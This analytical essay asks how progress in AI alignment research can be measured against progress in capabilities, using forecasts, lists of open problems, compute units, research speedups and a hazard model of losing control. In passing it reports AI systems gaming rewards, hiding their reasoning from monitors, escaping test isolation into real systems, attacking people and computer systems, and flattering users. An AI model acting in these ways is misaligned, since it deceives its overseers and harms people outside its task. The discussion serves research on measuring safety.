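A biased sample would matter less if we could check how often its members had been right, as we can for capabilities. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that almost everyone had expected slower progress. Superforecasters and the general public were furthest off, AI experts did better, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. The last row of the table comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, and the others come from Todd.

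| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics benchmark | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Length of task a model completes with 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| AI solves an open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | Median AI researcher, December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |
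| Best score on the hard part of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | Median expert, late 2025: 33% by the end of 2030 | At least 33% soon after the survey closed |

Todd attributes part of his error to not fully appreciating that, on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2 to 4 percent is as large a step as one from 10 to 20 percent.

One group of forecasters predicted AI benchmark results closely but underestimated revenue. Epoch AI scored 421 people's predictions about 2025. Most of these people expected very powerful AI fairly soon. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40 percent, and the result was 40.7 percent. They were slightly too optimistic about a software benchmark. They expected the combined annualized revenue of three AI companies to reach $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion.

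No comparable record exists for whether alignment is on track. Alexander (2026) notes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that a prediction market can pay out only on observable events. Nobody has defined an observable event that would count as solving alignment. Even if AGI arrived safely in 2030, we would not know whether the field had been on track in 2024, because the problem might have been easy. A catastrophe would presumably settle the question, but few people would survive to evaluate the forecasts.

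Narrower forecasts are possible. Greenblatt, for example, gave a 70 percent chance that current problems would be greatly reduced within a year, although people could dispute what counts as "greatly". The forecasters in Epoch AI's study gave a 65 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for model autonomy from low to medium, which it did. They also predicted its rating for persuasion, but that question could not be resolved because OpenAI dropped the category. Both ratings concern a model's capabilities rather than its alignment. Someone could also predict the next model's audit score, which would test how well they understood the audit.

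The experts' verdicts are hard to correct because only forecasts of capabilities can be scored. Most of AE Studio's respondents did not expect AGI within five years. If they underestimated capabilities as badly as other people did, they had less time than they thought, and their answer of "somewhat disagree" was too hopeful. But they may have underestimated alignment as well, since Dalrymple was surprised by how well models turned out. Correcting only for the first error will make alignment look further behind than the evidence supports.

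### Comparing discoveries in pairs

Experts may be more reliable when they have to judge less at once. For a 2018 *Atlantic* article on whether science was slowing down, Stripe co-founder Patrick Collison and physicist Michael Nielsen asked physicists which of two Nobel-winning discoveries had contributed more to scientific understanding. A physicist might compare the discovery of the neutron with that of the faint radiation left over from the Big Bang.

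93 physicists compared 1,370 pairs of discoveries. A decade's score was the chance that one of its discoveries would be judged more important than a discovery from another decade. The decades from the 1910s through the 1930s scored especially high, and later decades did not surpass them. Because the number of scientists and the money spent on science had grown enormously, Collison and Nielsen concluded that the same effort in science now produces much less.

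This design needs no unit, because each judge only decides which of two discoveries is more important. It also meets Chang's requirement that any comparison specify the respect in which things are compared, which here is importance. Researchers could use it to ask whether alignment's best results of 2026 are more important than those of 2023, without a benchmark. They could also pair results from the two fields, such as a method for detecting deception and a method for training reasoning models.

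However, the winning percentages would not show how much either field had sped up. In this invented example, each field has three discoveries from an earlier year and three from a later one, and the judges know each discovery's true importance.

| | Earlier discoveries | Later discoveries | Comparisons won by later ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field A | 10, 11, 12 | 13, 14, 15 | 9 of 9 |
| Field B | 10, 40, 160 | 20, 80, 320 | 6 of 9 |

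Field B's discoveries doubled in importance while Field A's total rose by only 27 percent, but Field A has the better record in comparisons. Its discoveries are so similar in importance that a small improvement wins every comparison. Comparing A's discoveries directly with B's would avoid this mistake, but would still only rank them, without showing how much they differ in importance.

Cross-field comparisons would also need judges who know both fields and agree on what "important" means. A capabilities researcher might judge a discovery by what it made possible, while an alignment researcher might judge it by how much it reduced the risk of disaster. RLHF would belong on a list of important discoveries in either field. Some of the most important recent work on capabilities would be missing from such lists because companies keep it secret.

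Collison and Nielsen could also rely on the Nobel committees to choose the discoveries, usually after decades of hindsight. Someone would have to choose the alignment results, and many are only a year or two old. Their importance depends largely on whether they will work on systems nobody has built yet. Picking the ten best results from each field would also hide any difference in how many good results each field had produced.

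Even perfect judges would compare only finished research. They could prefer ten excellent discoveries about making models honest in nearly every comparison, even if nobody had learned anything that year about supervising systems more capable than people.

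## Lists of open problems and how many have been solved

In principle, anyone can measure a field's progress by taking an old list of open problems and counting how many have since been solved. Four lists are prominent enough to serve as baselines.

### Four lists from 2016 to 2025

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, described five problems that could lead an AI system to cause accidents. They wanted problems that researchers could already study by experiment, and illustrated each one with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

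| Problem | How the cleaning robot could go wrong |
|---|---|
| Negative side effects | It knocks over a vase because that is the fastest way to clean. |
| Reward hacking | Its reward depends on finding no mess, so it disables its own vision. |
| Scalable oversight | It can't ask people about every object, so it throws away a phone along with the candy wrappers. |
| Safe exploration | It experiments with mopping and puts a wet mop in an electrical outlet. |
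| Distributional shift | It uses habits from the office on a factory floor, where they are dangerous. |

Side effects and reward hacking arise when the designer gives the robot the wrong goal. Scalable oversight matters when the designer can recognize good behavior but checking it often is impractical. Safe exploration and distributional shift concern a robot that has the right goal but learns from risky experiments or from too narrow a range of experience.

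*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) lists 12 problems in four areas: robustness, monitoring, alignment and "systemic safety", which includes using AI to defend computers against attack. Only five of the 12 come under alignment. The paper rates each problem for importance, neglect and tractability.

*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), by David Krueger and colleagues, lists 18 challenges and more than 200 research questions. The challenges fall into three categories: scientific understanding of language models, methods for developing and deploying them, and problems that are both social and technical.

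The newest list, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), covers only interpretability, one branch of safety research. It had about 30 contributors and groups the problems by topic rather than numbering them. One problem concerns probes, simple tools for detecting a concept in a model's internal activity. A probe can show, for example, that some activity goes along with deception without showing that it causes the deception.

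The 2016 problems are ways a system can fail, while many of the 2025 problems are gaps in a research method. Researchers could fill all those gaps without making any model behave better, although doing so would better equip them to improve models' behavior.

### Scoring the list of 2016

The 2016 list is the easiest to score because it is short and ten years old, but scoring it first requires a rule for what counts as solved. Under a strict rule, a problem is solved only if developers have a method that reliably prevents it. Under a looser rule, it is solved if newer models in use show it clearly less than older ones did. Under a commercial rule, it is solved if companies and their customers now use the models despite it.

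A steep drop in destructive actions on one of Anthropic's tests suggests that side effects have become less common. They still occur, however. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) mentions attacks by Claude and other AI systems on real people and computer systems. In October 2026, Anthropic also published a report on unintended actions by Claude during tests and internal use, according to its *Alignment* page.

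In 2016, Amodei and colleagues looked for a general way to discourage side effects, such as penalizing an agent for having too much influence over its surroundings. They showed that a standard measure of influence would not work because it depends on how many distinct outcomes the agent can choose between. A button that cuts off power to a million homes adds little to that measure, since the agent can only press it or leave it alone. Today's models probably avoid most side effects because they have learned from text and later training what people object to. The problem has shrunk, but nobody has found the general penalty that Amodei and colleagues were looking for.

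The evidence on reward hacking is less encouraging. METR and AISI found cheating in recent models, and their findings show no sign of a decline across the industry. People nevertheless use these models to write a great deal of software.

How much of scalable oversight has been solved depends on the definition. In 2016 the problem was that human judgment is too expensive to consult at every step. RLHF solves much of that, because a second model can learn to predict human ratings and score far more answers than people could. Researchers now mostly use the term for supervising systems that outperform their supervisors. Leike's team made very little progress on the hard, fuzzy part of that problem in 2025, and in some respects supervision is getting harder. Lindsey reports that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. OpenAI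 found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Insiders at Anthropic and OpenAI gave hidden reasoning as one reason their strongest models might be unsafe to release, so this problem does limit how the models are used.

Developers have mostly avoided the problem of safe exploration by letting models practice in simulated or isolated environments. This works only if the isolation holds, and it failed in the four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems. Those cases happened during testing rather than training, but both rely on isolation as a precaution. No published series of measurements shows whether newer models explore more safely.

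Distributional shift is also a smaller problem than it was in 2016, because models now handle unfamiliar inputs much better. Capabilities research probably produced much of this improvement, since scores on older robustness tests rise with general capability. But Amodei and colleagues were especially worried about silent and unpredictable mistakes in new surroundings. Mythos 5 made roughly this kind of mistake in AISI's cybersecurity test, where its reasoning often described real targets as simulated.

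| Problem | Fully solved | Reduced in deployed systems | No longer holding back use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side effects | No | Yes | Yes |
| Reward hacking | No | Unclear | Yes |
| Scalable oversight | No | Yes, as defined in 2016 | No |
| Safe exploration | No | Unclear | Yes |
| Distributional shift | No | Yes | Yes |
| Total | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

Ten years of work has therefore dealt with none, three or four of the five problems, depending on the rule. Several entries are debatable. Using the modern meaning of scalable oversight lowers the total of three to two. Anyone who wants to give a model a long, hard-to-check project would say that reward hacking still limits use, which lowers the total of four to three.

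The three rules differ in what they measure, not just in how strict they are. Reward hacking may be as common as ever without deterring customers. Scalable oversight has improved in its original sense but still holds back the strongest models. The commercial rule partly measures how much risk companies and customers will accept, so if competition makes them less cautious, the tally rises even without progress in alignment research.

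### How mathematics certifies success

FrontierMath is a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check, so it is easy to tell whether a model has solved one. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), a typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant field several hours, and the hardest take days. Models solved less than 2 percent of the problems when Epoch AI introduced the benchmark. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* shows that the best score had risen to 24 percent after the release of o3. By September 2026, models had reached 94 percent.

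In June 2026 Epoch AI released a new version of FrontierMath that addressed errors in 42 percent of the problems. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that every model scored higher on the new version, though their ranking was similar. The best model then scored 87 percent on the main set of problems, but part of the rise since o3 came from repairing the test. Epoch AI could find and correct the errors because each problem has a right answer, but nobody could audit the table of 2016 problems in that way.

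A proof is stronger evidence than a benchmark score. In 2026 an OpenAI model settled the unit distance conjecture, a famous problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, given a fixed number of points. The proof was 18 pages long. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a later project that translated it into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The translation was 1.2 million lines long, mainly because it had to derive a deep theorem that the 18-page version could cite.

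After such a check, people mainly need to verify that the Lean statement matches what the mathematician meant. One valid proof then settles the question permanently, whereas no single good result can show that a model will never cause harm. Hendrycks and colleagues mention a proof of the four-color theorem that passed peer review but was found to be flawed years later. They argue that safety methods need a similar test of time. Computer checking has largely removed that wait in mathematics, but alignment has no equivalent.

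### Research or its results

A theorem proved by a model shows what the model can do. It is much weaker evidence of how fast capabilities research is moving, because a company can also solve more problems by spending more money.

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes a benchmark of 68 unsolved conjectures. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who runs a website about problems posed by Erdős, chose conjectures he considered important and difficult. Each model gets one attempt at each conjecture, with up to $300 of computing and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the four other models tested at the launch solved none.

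Epoch AI then gave the same model, GPT-6 Astra, more attempts, often with larger budgets and different setups. The model solved three more of the conjectures, which raised the count from two to five. The total cost of the solutions rose from about $20,000 to more than $220,000.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AI systems had together solved 17 of the 68 problems (25 percent) by October 29. Many of those solutions were among the more than 700 proofs OpenAI had released that month. The 25 percent is not directly comparable with the 3 percent from two months earlier, because the earlier figure is one model's score under a fixed budget, while the later one includes everyone's solutions at any price. AI companies have also disclosed little about how they obtain such results, so outsiders can't tell how much came from better methods and how much from more computing.

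GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 all solved none of the listed problems, although they differ in general capability. A list on which nearly every model scores zero can miss years of improvement and then suddenly show a lot of it.

The two fields' lists also contain different kinds of problems. Alignment lists contain research questions, such as how to supervise a system with little human effort, while FrontierMath contains tasks for finished models. A comparable list for capabilities research would include questions such as how to make a model learn as much as a person does from as little data, and some of those could stay open while models set records in mathematics. The alignment counterpart of FrontierMath is a behavior test, such as an automated audit that produces a misalignment score. Comparing 94 percent on FrontierMath with zero of five alignment problems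 therefore compares one field's outcomes with the other field's unanswered questions.

Some items on safety lists are tasks too, and capabilities research may complete them. Hendrycks and colleagues proposed building AI systems that find software vulnerabilities, predict world events and do well in a philosophy olympiad. A more capable model would be better at all three, even if safety researchers had contributed nothing.

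### Why counts mislead

Problems on the same list can differ greatly in difficulty and importance. Bloom's website lists 1,217 Erdős problems, of which 652 were unsolved in late summer 2026. Epoch AI notes that some became central to whole fields of mathematics, while others attracted little attention and needed only modest effort. Bloom estimated that AI had previously solved only three to five problems as hard and significant as the 68. A count of the Erdős problems that AI has solved could therefore reflect major discoveries or many easy problems that had received little attention. When Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* team introduced another benchmark of unsolved problems in January 2026, it asked whether the first problems solved by AI were significant and how hard people had tried to solve them.

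A count also depends on how finely the work is divided. The 2024 list can be counted as three categories, 18 challenges or more than 200 questions. If researchers answered 20 questions that all belonged to one challenge, they would have finished about a tenth of the questions but at most one eighteenth of the challenges. Even Bloom's carefully chosen list has this problem. One item concerns the number of colors needed to paint a plane so that no two points one unit apart share a color. The answer is 5, 6 or 7, and the benchmark has a separate conjecture for each. Proving one would disprove the other two, so a single discovery could add three to the count.

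Authors restate or drop problems from one list to the next. Hendrycks and colleagues describe their list as a revised and expanded collection, focused on problems that remained unsolved after five years. Reward hacking reappears as "proxy gaming", side effects come under "unintended consequences", and distributional shift becomes part of robustness to rare events. Scalable oversight and safe exploration have no entries of their own among the 12.

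Two of the five problems have no heading of their own in the 2021 list, but researchers had not solved them. Ideas from both appear under other headings, and scalable oversight is now one of the field's main concerns. John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt worked on both lists, so the differences can't all come from one group misunderstanding the other. The 2021 paper says that safety researchers had discarded some earlier problems, but a problem's absence from a list doesn't show whether researchers solved it, renamed it or lost interest in it.

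Lists also grow as researchers learn more. The 2021 list added the problem of finding dangerous abilities that a model picks up without its designers' knowledge. One reason was that larger versions of GPT-3 had learned arithmetic without being specifically trained to do it. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) notes that safety has a wider scope in the 2021 list than in the 2016 list, and includes monitoring and the system's surroundings.

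Suppose a list has ten problems and researchers solve five. Their work then uncovers ten new problems, of which they solve one. The share solved has dropped from 50 to 30 percent, although the field has solved more problems and understands its task better. But if five of the new problems exist only because models have become more dangerous, the drop does reflect a real setback, and the count alone doesn't distinguish this case from the first.

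Capabilities researchers also find new problems, but they tend to count them separately from the old ones. When models had nearly exhausted FrontierMath, Epoch AI put the 68 Erdős conjectures in a new benchmark instead of adding them to FrontierMath, which would have lowered every model's score. Each capability list therefore ends in success, while alignment researchers tend to present their new problems as part of the same unfinished job. Some of the apparent gap between the fields comes from this difference in counting.

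Finally, the count depends on which problems somebody chose to list. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) observes that the 2016 authors surveyed 170 papers and proposed a subset of the problems in them. They avoided extreme scenarios about superintelligence, which they thought led to speculation. Critics such as plex, who think those scenarios are the whole problem, would not be reassured even by five solutions out of five. The 2024 paper also tested three of the definitions against accidents and other failures in real use to look for what they left out. Researchers could therefore solve a problem as written without preventing the harm it was meant to describe.

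### When a research team drops its goal

Goals that researchers set aside are the hardest to tally. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks completely by breaking a model into understandable parts and working out how they interact. On December 3, 2026, Lindsey announced that the team's priorities had shifted substantially over the past year. The team now focuses on research likely to help with safety immediately or within about 6 to 18 months, along with some basic science of how models think and generalize.

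The update gives several reasons. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved hard to obtain. Anthropic needs to investigate misbehavior that has already happened. It also needs ways to inspect models' internal activity directly, because models increasingly reason without writing anything down. Translating that activity into ordinary text is proving feasible. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary defense.

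Under the strict rule, full understanding of a model remains unsolved. But a tally that recorded only this would omit the monitors, which may be more useful than many completed items. Removing the abandoned goal from the list would be worse, because giving up would then count as progress. For example, if researchers have solved three of ten problems and give up on two others, deleting those two raises the share solved from 30 to 37.5 percent.

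It is unclear whether the change is good or bad news about the pace of alignment research. The team may have discovered that an easier approach gives most of the benefit, or it may have run out of time for a plan that would have given stronger assurance, or both. The update links some of the urgency to more capable models, so faster progress in capabilities appears to have changed what alignment researchers try to do, as well as how soon they need to finish.

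Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar change a year earlier. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda, Josh Engels and colleagues describe moving from ambitious reverse-engineering toward problems that bear directly on making AGI go well, with experiments to measure their progress. The fact that two rival companies reached much the same view makes it more likely that the original goal was too hard or too slow. However, they did not reach it in isolation, since Lindsey, Nanda and Arthur Conmy, also on the Google team, had all helped write the 2025 list of open problems.

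That list still works as a record of what the field wanted to know in early 2025. It is weaker as a measure of progress, because some of its authors' employers changed their minds about which answers they needed before anyone could count the solutions.

### What a usable list would need

Epoch AI's Erdős benchmark has most of the features that alignment lists lack. Its organizers fixed the set of problems on a known date, stated in advance what would count as a solution, and gave every model the same budget. They also keep solved problems on the list and record how and when each was solved. If solutions leak into the training data of later models, the organizers can exclude those problems for every model and still compare them fairly.

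Safety researchers can do some of this. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal that by January 1, 2027, its internal method for finding jailbreaks would do at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty program combined. The program pays outsiders for reporting jailbreaks. The company said it would judge success by a report comparing the two sets of findings. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company completed the goal on October 6 and removed it from the current roadmap on October 19, keeping the original wording in an archive.

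This goal is much easier to score than "robustness", but it has limits. Anthropic wrote the goal and judged its own success. The original wording covers chemical and biological weapons, while the bounties used for the comparison concerned safeguards against biological weapons. The goal also concerns misuse rather than alignment, and it compares the company with outside testers, who may be much less skilled than a determined government.

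Alignment problems would need criteria of the same kind. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest planting hidden flaws in a model to see whether a detection method finds them, and having some researchers attack while others audit. A criterion for scalable oversight could build on this by requiring a team to find, say, 95 of 100 subtle flaws that outsiders had planted in a capable model's work, while raising no more than five false alarms in 100 sound pieces of work. The team would have to settle on its method before the outsiders chose the flaws. Everyone would then know what a passing team had achieved, though passing would not prove that the method catches flaws a model introduces by itself, which may look quite different.

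Safety methods can fail later, so it should also be possible to mark a solved problem as unsolved again. The organizers could call a solution provisional until it has survived, say, two years of attacks and the next generation of models. New problems should go on a new list with its own date, so that they don't change the old score. Dropped problems should stay on the old list as unsolved.

To compare alignment with capabilities, the organizers would need a second list, written at the same time, of open questions about how to build more capable systems. Solving 60 percent of one list and 40 percent of the other would show that the first field had moved faster only if the two lists were equally difficult. Before seeing the results, people from both fields would have to agree on how much each problem counts.

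That agreement may be the hardest part. Under the commercial rule, four of the five problems from 2016 no longer hold back use, so the score is 80 percent if all five have equal weight. Someone who thinks that scalable oversight, the remaining one, is most of the problem might give it 60 percent of the weight and the others 10 percent each, which would lower the score to 40 percent on the same evidence. If the two sides can't agree, the organizers could publish both scores. Readers would see how much of the dispute is about what researchers have achieved and how much is about which problems matter.

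## Attempts to put both fields on one scale

Nobody would need to negotiate weights if a single unit measured progress in both fields. The main candidates are time, computing power, research productivity and risk.

### Time

We can estimate how many years each field needs to reach an important milestone and compare the estimates. In a 2023 forum exchange, one participant wrote that alignment research was quite a bit closer to a solution than it had been ten years earlier. Another replied that this could be true even if the trends put a solution 200 years away and superintelligence 14 years away. These figures were illustrative, not a forecast, but both are in years.

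Predicting a completion date from a trend requires knowing what share of the work is finished. If a field completes 5 percent of its work in ten years, it needs another 190 years at the same pace. The optimist in the exchange thought alignment was 50 to 70 percent complete. If that progress also took ten years, the rest would take about 4 to 10 more. Depending on the estimate used, the same decade of research would therefore lead to a solution well before superintelligence or almost two centuries after it.

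The optimist later withdrew one of the main claims behind the estimate, that researchers had solved the problem of models that only pretend to share their developers' goals. The skeptic conceded that one slow decade does not mean the next will be. Neither could cite a measurement of the total amount of work. This may be why so few people had a date in mind when Apart Research asked for one in 2022.

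*Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?*, a forum post, describes two scenarios in which AI speeds up the two fields at different times. In World 1, AI makes capabilities research ten times faster in 2030, but alignment research gets no large speedup until 2032. In World 2, AI helps researchers solve key alignment problems from 2030, and capabilities research speeds up only in 2032.

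Suppose that each speedup is tenfold and starts in January. By January 2032, capabilities research in World 1 has made 20 years' worth of progress at its old pace, and alignment research has made two years' worth. In World 2 the numbers are reversed. A two-year gap between the speedups thus produces an 18-year gap in the work done, which is why the post treats the order of the speedups as more important than their exact dates.

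"Years of progress at the old pace" measures each field against its own past, so it isn't a shared unit. A year of alignment research at the old pace may have completed a much smaller share of the work needed than a year of capabilities research did. If the skeptic's figure of 200 years were right, World 2 would still have 180 years of alignment work left in 2032.

### Compute

Capabilities researchers can already express very different inventions in one unit. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Tom Davidson and colleagues reviewed techniques that improve a model after its main training, such as teaching it to use a web browser. They converted each improvement into a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute (the amount of calculation used in training) to get the same result. Most of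 the techniques were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase, and some to more than a twentyfold one.

Suppose that a model's score on a test rises by b points whenever training compute rises tenfold, and that a new technique adds g points. The compute-equivalent gain is

10^(g / b)

Suppose a capabilities benchmark score rises linearly with the logarithm of compute. If ten times the compute adds 10 points and a new technique adds 5, the technique has the same effect as using about 3.2 times the compute. We could try the same calculation for an alignment method that adds 5 points to a safety score.

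| Effect of ten times the compute on the safety score | Compute-equivalent gain of the method |
|---|---|
| 10 points higher | 3.2 |
| 5 points higher | 10 |
| 1 point higher | 100,000 |
| No change | Undefined |
| 5 points lower | 0.1 |

The method improves safety by the same amount in every row. When compute has no effect on the score, the formula divides by zero, because no amount of extra training would match the method. When compute makes the score worse, the answer of 0.1 is correct, since the developer could get the same safety by training with a tenth of the compute, but a number below 1 makes the improvement look like a loss.

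Compute-equivalent gain works for safety properties that improve as models grow, such as avoiding common misconceptions, but not for those that depend on separate alignment work. In the 2024 safetywashing study, for example, more capable models tended to flatter users more.

Compute has problems as a unit even for capabilities. Chan and colleagues propose tracking how much less compute developers need each year to reach a fixed level of performance. They point out that reaching 50 percent on a benchmark could take less compute every year while the best achievable score stayed at 75 percent. The gain from an invention also depends on the size of the training run. They cite a comparison in which the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design in one set of training runs and 26 times as efficient in runs 30 times larger.

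Another way to use compute is to measure the alignment tax, which is the extra compute needed to build an aligned system instead of an equally capable unaligned one. If an ordinary model reaches some level of capability with 100 units of compute and an aligned model needs 120, the tax is 20 percent. If better methods halve the compute needed for that level every year, a 20 percent tax equals a delay of about three months. Cutting the tax to 10 percent would reduce the delay to less than two months, so we can express an alignment advance in months of capabilities progress.

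But researchers can calculate the alignment tax only when somebody knows how to build the aligned system. Nobody yet knows how to reliably supervise a system far more capable than its supervisors, so the tax for doing that can't be calculated. A falling tax can also be misleading, since a company could lower it by accepting a less aligned model. The tax on RLHF was probably negative for some customers, because the technique made models more useful.

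### Research productivity

Economists have compared progress in fields as different as computer chips and farming. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb use the formula

research productivity = growth rate of the field's output / effective number of researchers

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" calculates the effective number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wage of a highly skilled worker. For chips, output is the number of transistors that fit on one, which doubled about every two years for decades. But keeping up that pace eventually took more than 18 times as many effective researchers as in the early 1970s, so research productivity fell by a factor of more than 18.

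A growth rate is a change divided by the starting level, so it requires a ratio scale, which is a scale with a true zero. Transistor counts meet this requirement, but the zero of a capability index is arbitrary. Moving that zero would change the calculated research productivity even if the research stayed the same.

Having a true zero is not enough to determine which quantity to use. When a model's failure rate halves from 10 to 5 percent, its pass rate grows by only 5.6 percent but the number of tasks per failure doubles, so the same research can look barely productive or very productive depending on the measure. Transistor counts have an advantage here because chip makers had long agreed that they mattered.

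Even with a good scale, research productivity doesn't show which field is moving faster. If capabilities grow by 100 percent a year with 10,000 researchers and alignment grows by 30 percent with 300, alignment researchers are ten times as productive (0.1 percent each, compared with 0.01 percent), but their field is growing more slowly. Productivity might help a funder decide where to hire, but someone asking whether alignment lags needs the growth rates.

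The number of researchers is also becoming a worse measure of effort as AI takes over more of the work. Chan and colleagues think headcount could fall if a few people with AI tools can do most of the research. It could also stay high or rise as long as people are the bottleneck. They suggest also tracking how companies divide compute among research activities and what share of research spending goes to compute. To calculate research productivity separately for each field, a company would have to assign all of this spending to one field or the other, including spending on methods like RLHF.

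### Speedups from AI

A speedup is a ratio, so it has no unit. If AI doubles the pace of one field and triples the pace of the other, we can compare the two numbers directly. From them we can learn which field has accelerated more, but not which is faster, because the slower field can accelerate more and still be slower.

Chan and colleagues propose several ways to compare how much AI speeds up research in each field. Companies could test AI systems on research tasks from both fields, or run trials in which people do these tasks with and without AI. They could also ask safety teams and pretraining teams how much time AI tools save them. Existing tests mostly cover software engineering, so researchers would have to write new ones for work such as interpretability. Trials require expensive experts, and people often misjudge how much a tool has helped them.

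The same tool can speed up the two fields by different amounts. Suppose AI makes coding ten times faster and changes nothing else. A capabilities researcher who spent 80 percent of her time coding would finish a project in 28 percent of the old time, a speedup of 3.6 times. An alignment researcher who spent 40 percent of his time coding would need 64 percent, a speedup of 1.6 times. A survey limited to coding would record a tenfold speedup for both.

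*Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* tries to predict which field AI will speed up first. Its author rated five areas of safety research and five of capabilities research on seven factors, such as how clear the feedback is and how long the tasks take, then averaged these ratings with those from three AI models and combined them using weights. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher means easier to speed up, safety research averaged 5.21 and capabilities research 6.45. Alignment theory scored lowest, at 4.04. Agent scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and carry out long tasks, scored highest, at 7.35.

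The result depends heavily on two factors, each favoring a different field. Capabilities research has much clearer feedback (an average score of 7.5, compared with 3.4 for safety research). But it is more often held up by a shortage of compute, which extra AI labor does less to solve, so safety research scores better on that factor (8.1 compared with 4.5). Leaving out feedback shrinks the gap between the fields from 1.24 points to 0.08, and doubling the weight on compute shrinks it to 0.14.

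The author spent about a week on the forecast and warns that it is sensitive to the weights. A commenter also thought it was wrong about task length. The commenter argued that capabilities researchers need to measure how capable models are, and the obvious way to test a model that can do week-long tasks takes a week or more. Much alignment research could still proceed in tasks of minutes or hours. The author was willing to defer to the commenter.

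Feedback surely matters, so it is reasonable to expect capabilities research to speed up first. But we can't tell from the scores how far ahead it would be, because a gap of 1.24 points could mean a few months or many years.

The best-documented speedup so far is in capabilities. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's data on models, compute and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the main estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to help from AI.

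Lorica notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. The old pace is the one from March 2024 to October 2025, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The public models alone could be read as showing a single jump and no lasting change, but adding Anthropic's internal models raises the estimate on Anthropic's capability index to about 1.9. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

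Anthropic's safety policy uses a similar comparison. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the company reaches a threshold when capabilities progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause of the speedup. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. The company had written that it "may imminently meet" it.

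Both METR's estimate and Anthropic's threshold compare capabilities with their own past, so they would be the same whether alignment research had also doubled its pace or had stalled. To calculate a matching figure for alignment, researchers would need scores that are comparable from 2024 onward, and the audits have changed too much to provide them. METR's evidence also comes mostly from tasks with clear answers, while much of alignment research is on questions without them. We therefore can't assume that alignment research has sped up as much.

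### Risk

Most people who worry that alignment lags are worried about a catastrophe, so the chance of one is a natural unit. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, by the economist Li Gan, models an AI company during the period between two milestones. The first is an AI that fully automates software engineering, and the second is an AI that surpasses top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Capability rises from 0 to 1 over this period. The hazard, here the chance per month of irreversibly losing control of AI, is

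hazard = (h + k × v) × e^(−S)

The danger of operating the current model for a month is h, which rises with capability. The danger of moving to a stronger model is k per unit of capability gained, and capability rises at rate v. S is researchers' accumulated safety knowledge. Adding 0.69 to S halves the danger of the current model and of every later one.

This formula lets us measure both fields in the same unit, by counting how many times capabilities research doubles the hazard and how many times safety research halves it. In the paper's main scenario, the company moves at full speed for 18 months and uses 5 percent of its compute for safety research. Without any safety knowledge, the hazard would rise from about 0.0047 to 5.6 a month, which is about 10.2 doublings. Safety research provides about 2.2 halvings, so the hazard still doubles eight times and reaches 1.2 a month. At that rate,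 a catastrophe within the next month would be about 70 percent likely. By this measure, capabilities research advances more than four times as fast as safety research.

The paper also calculates how much time safety research would need to keep the hazard below a fixed limit of 0.0492 a month. Just operating the final model with no safety knowledge would carry a hazard of 2.82 a month.

- **Protection needed.** The final model's hazard is 57 times the limit, so safety research has to halve it about 5.8 times.
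- **Speed of learning.** With 5 percent of compute, a month of safety research removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard. Using all the compute means 20 times as much, but because of diminishing returns, researchers learn only 2.74 times as fast. One halving then takes 2.9 months.
- **Time needed.** All the halvings together take 17.2 months.
- **Time available.** The company has 30 months. These are the 18 months of full-speed development plus a delay of 12 months, about the time a rival would need to catch up.

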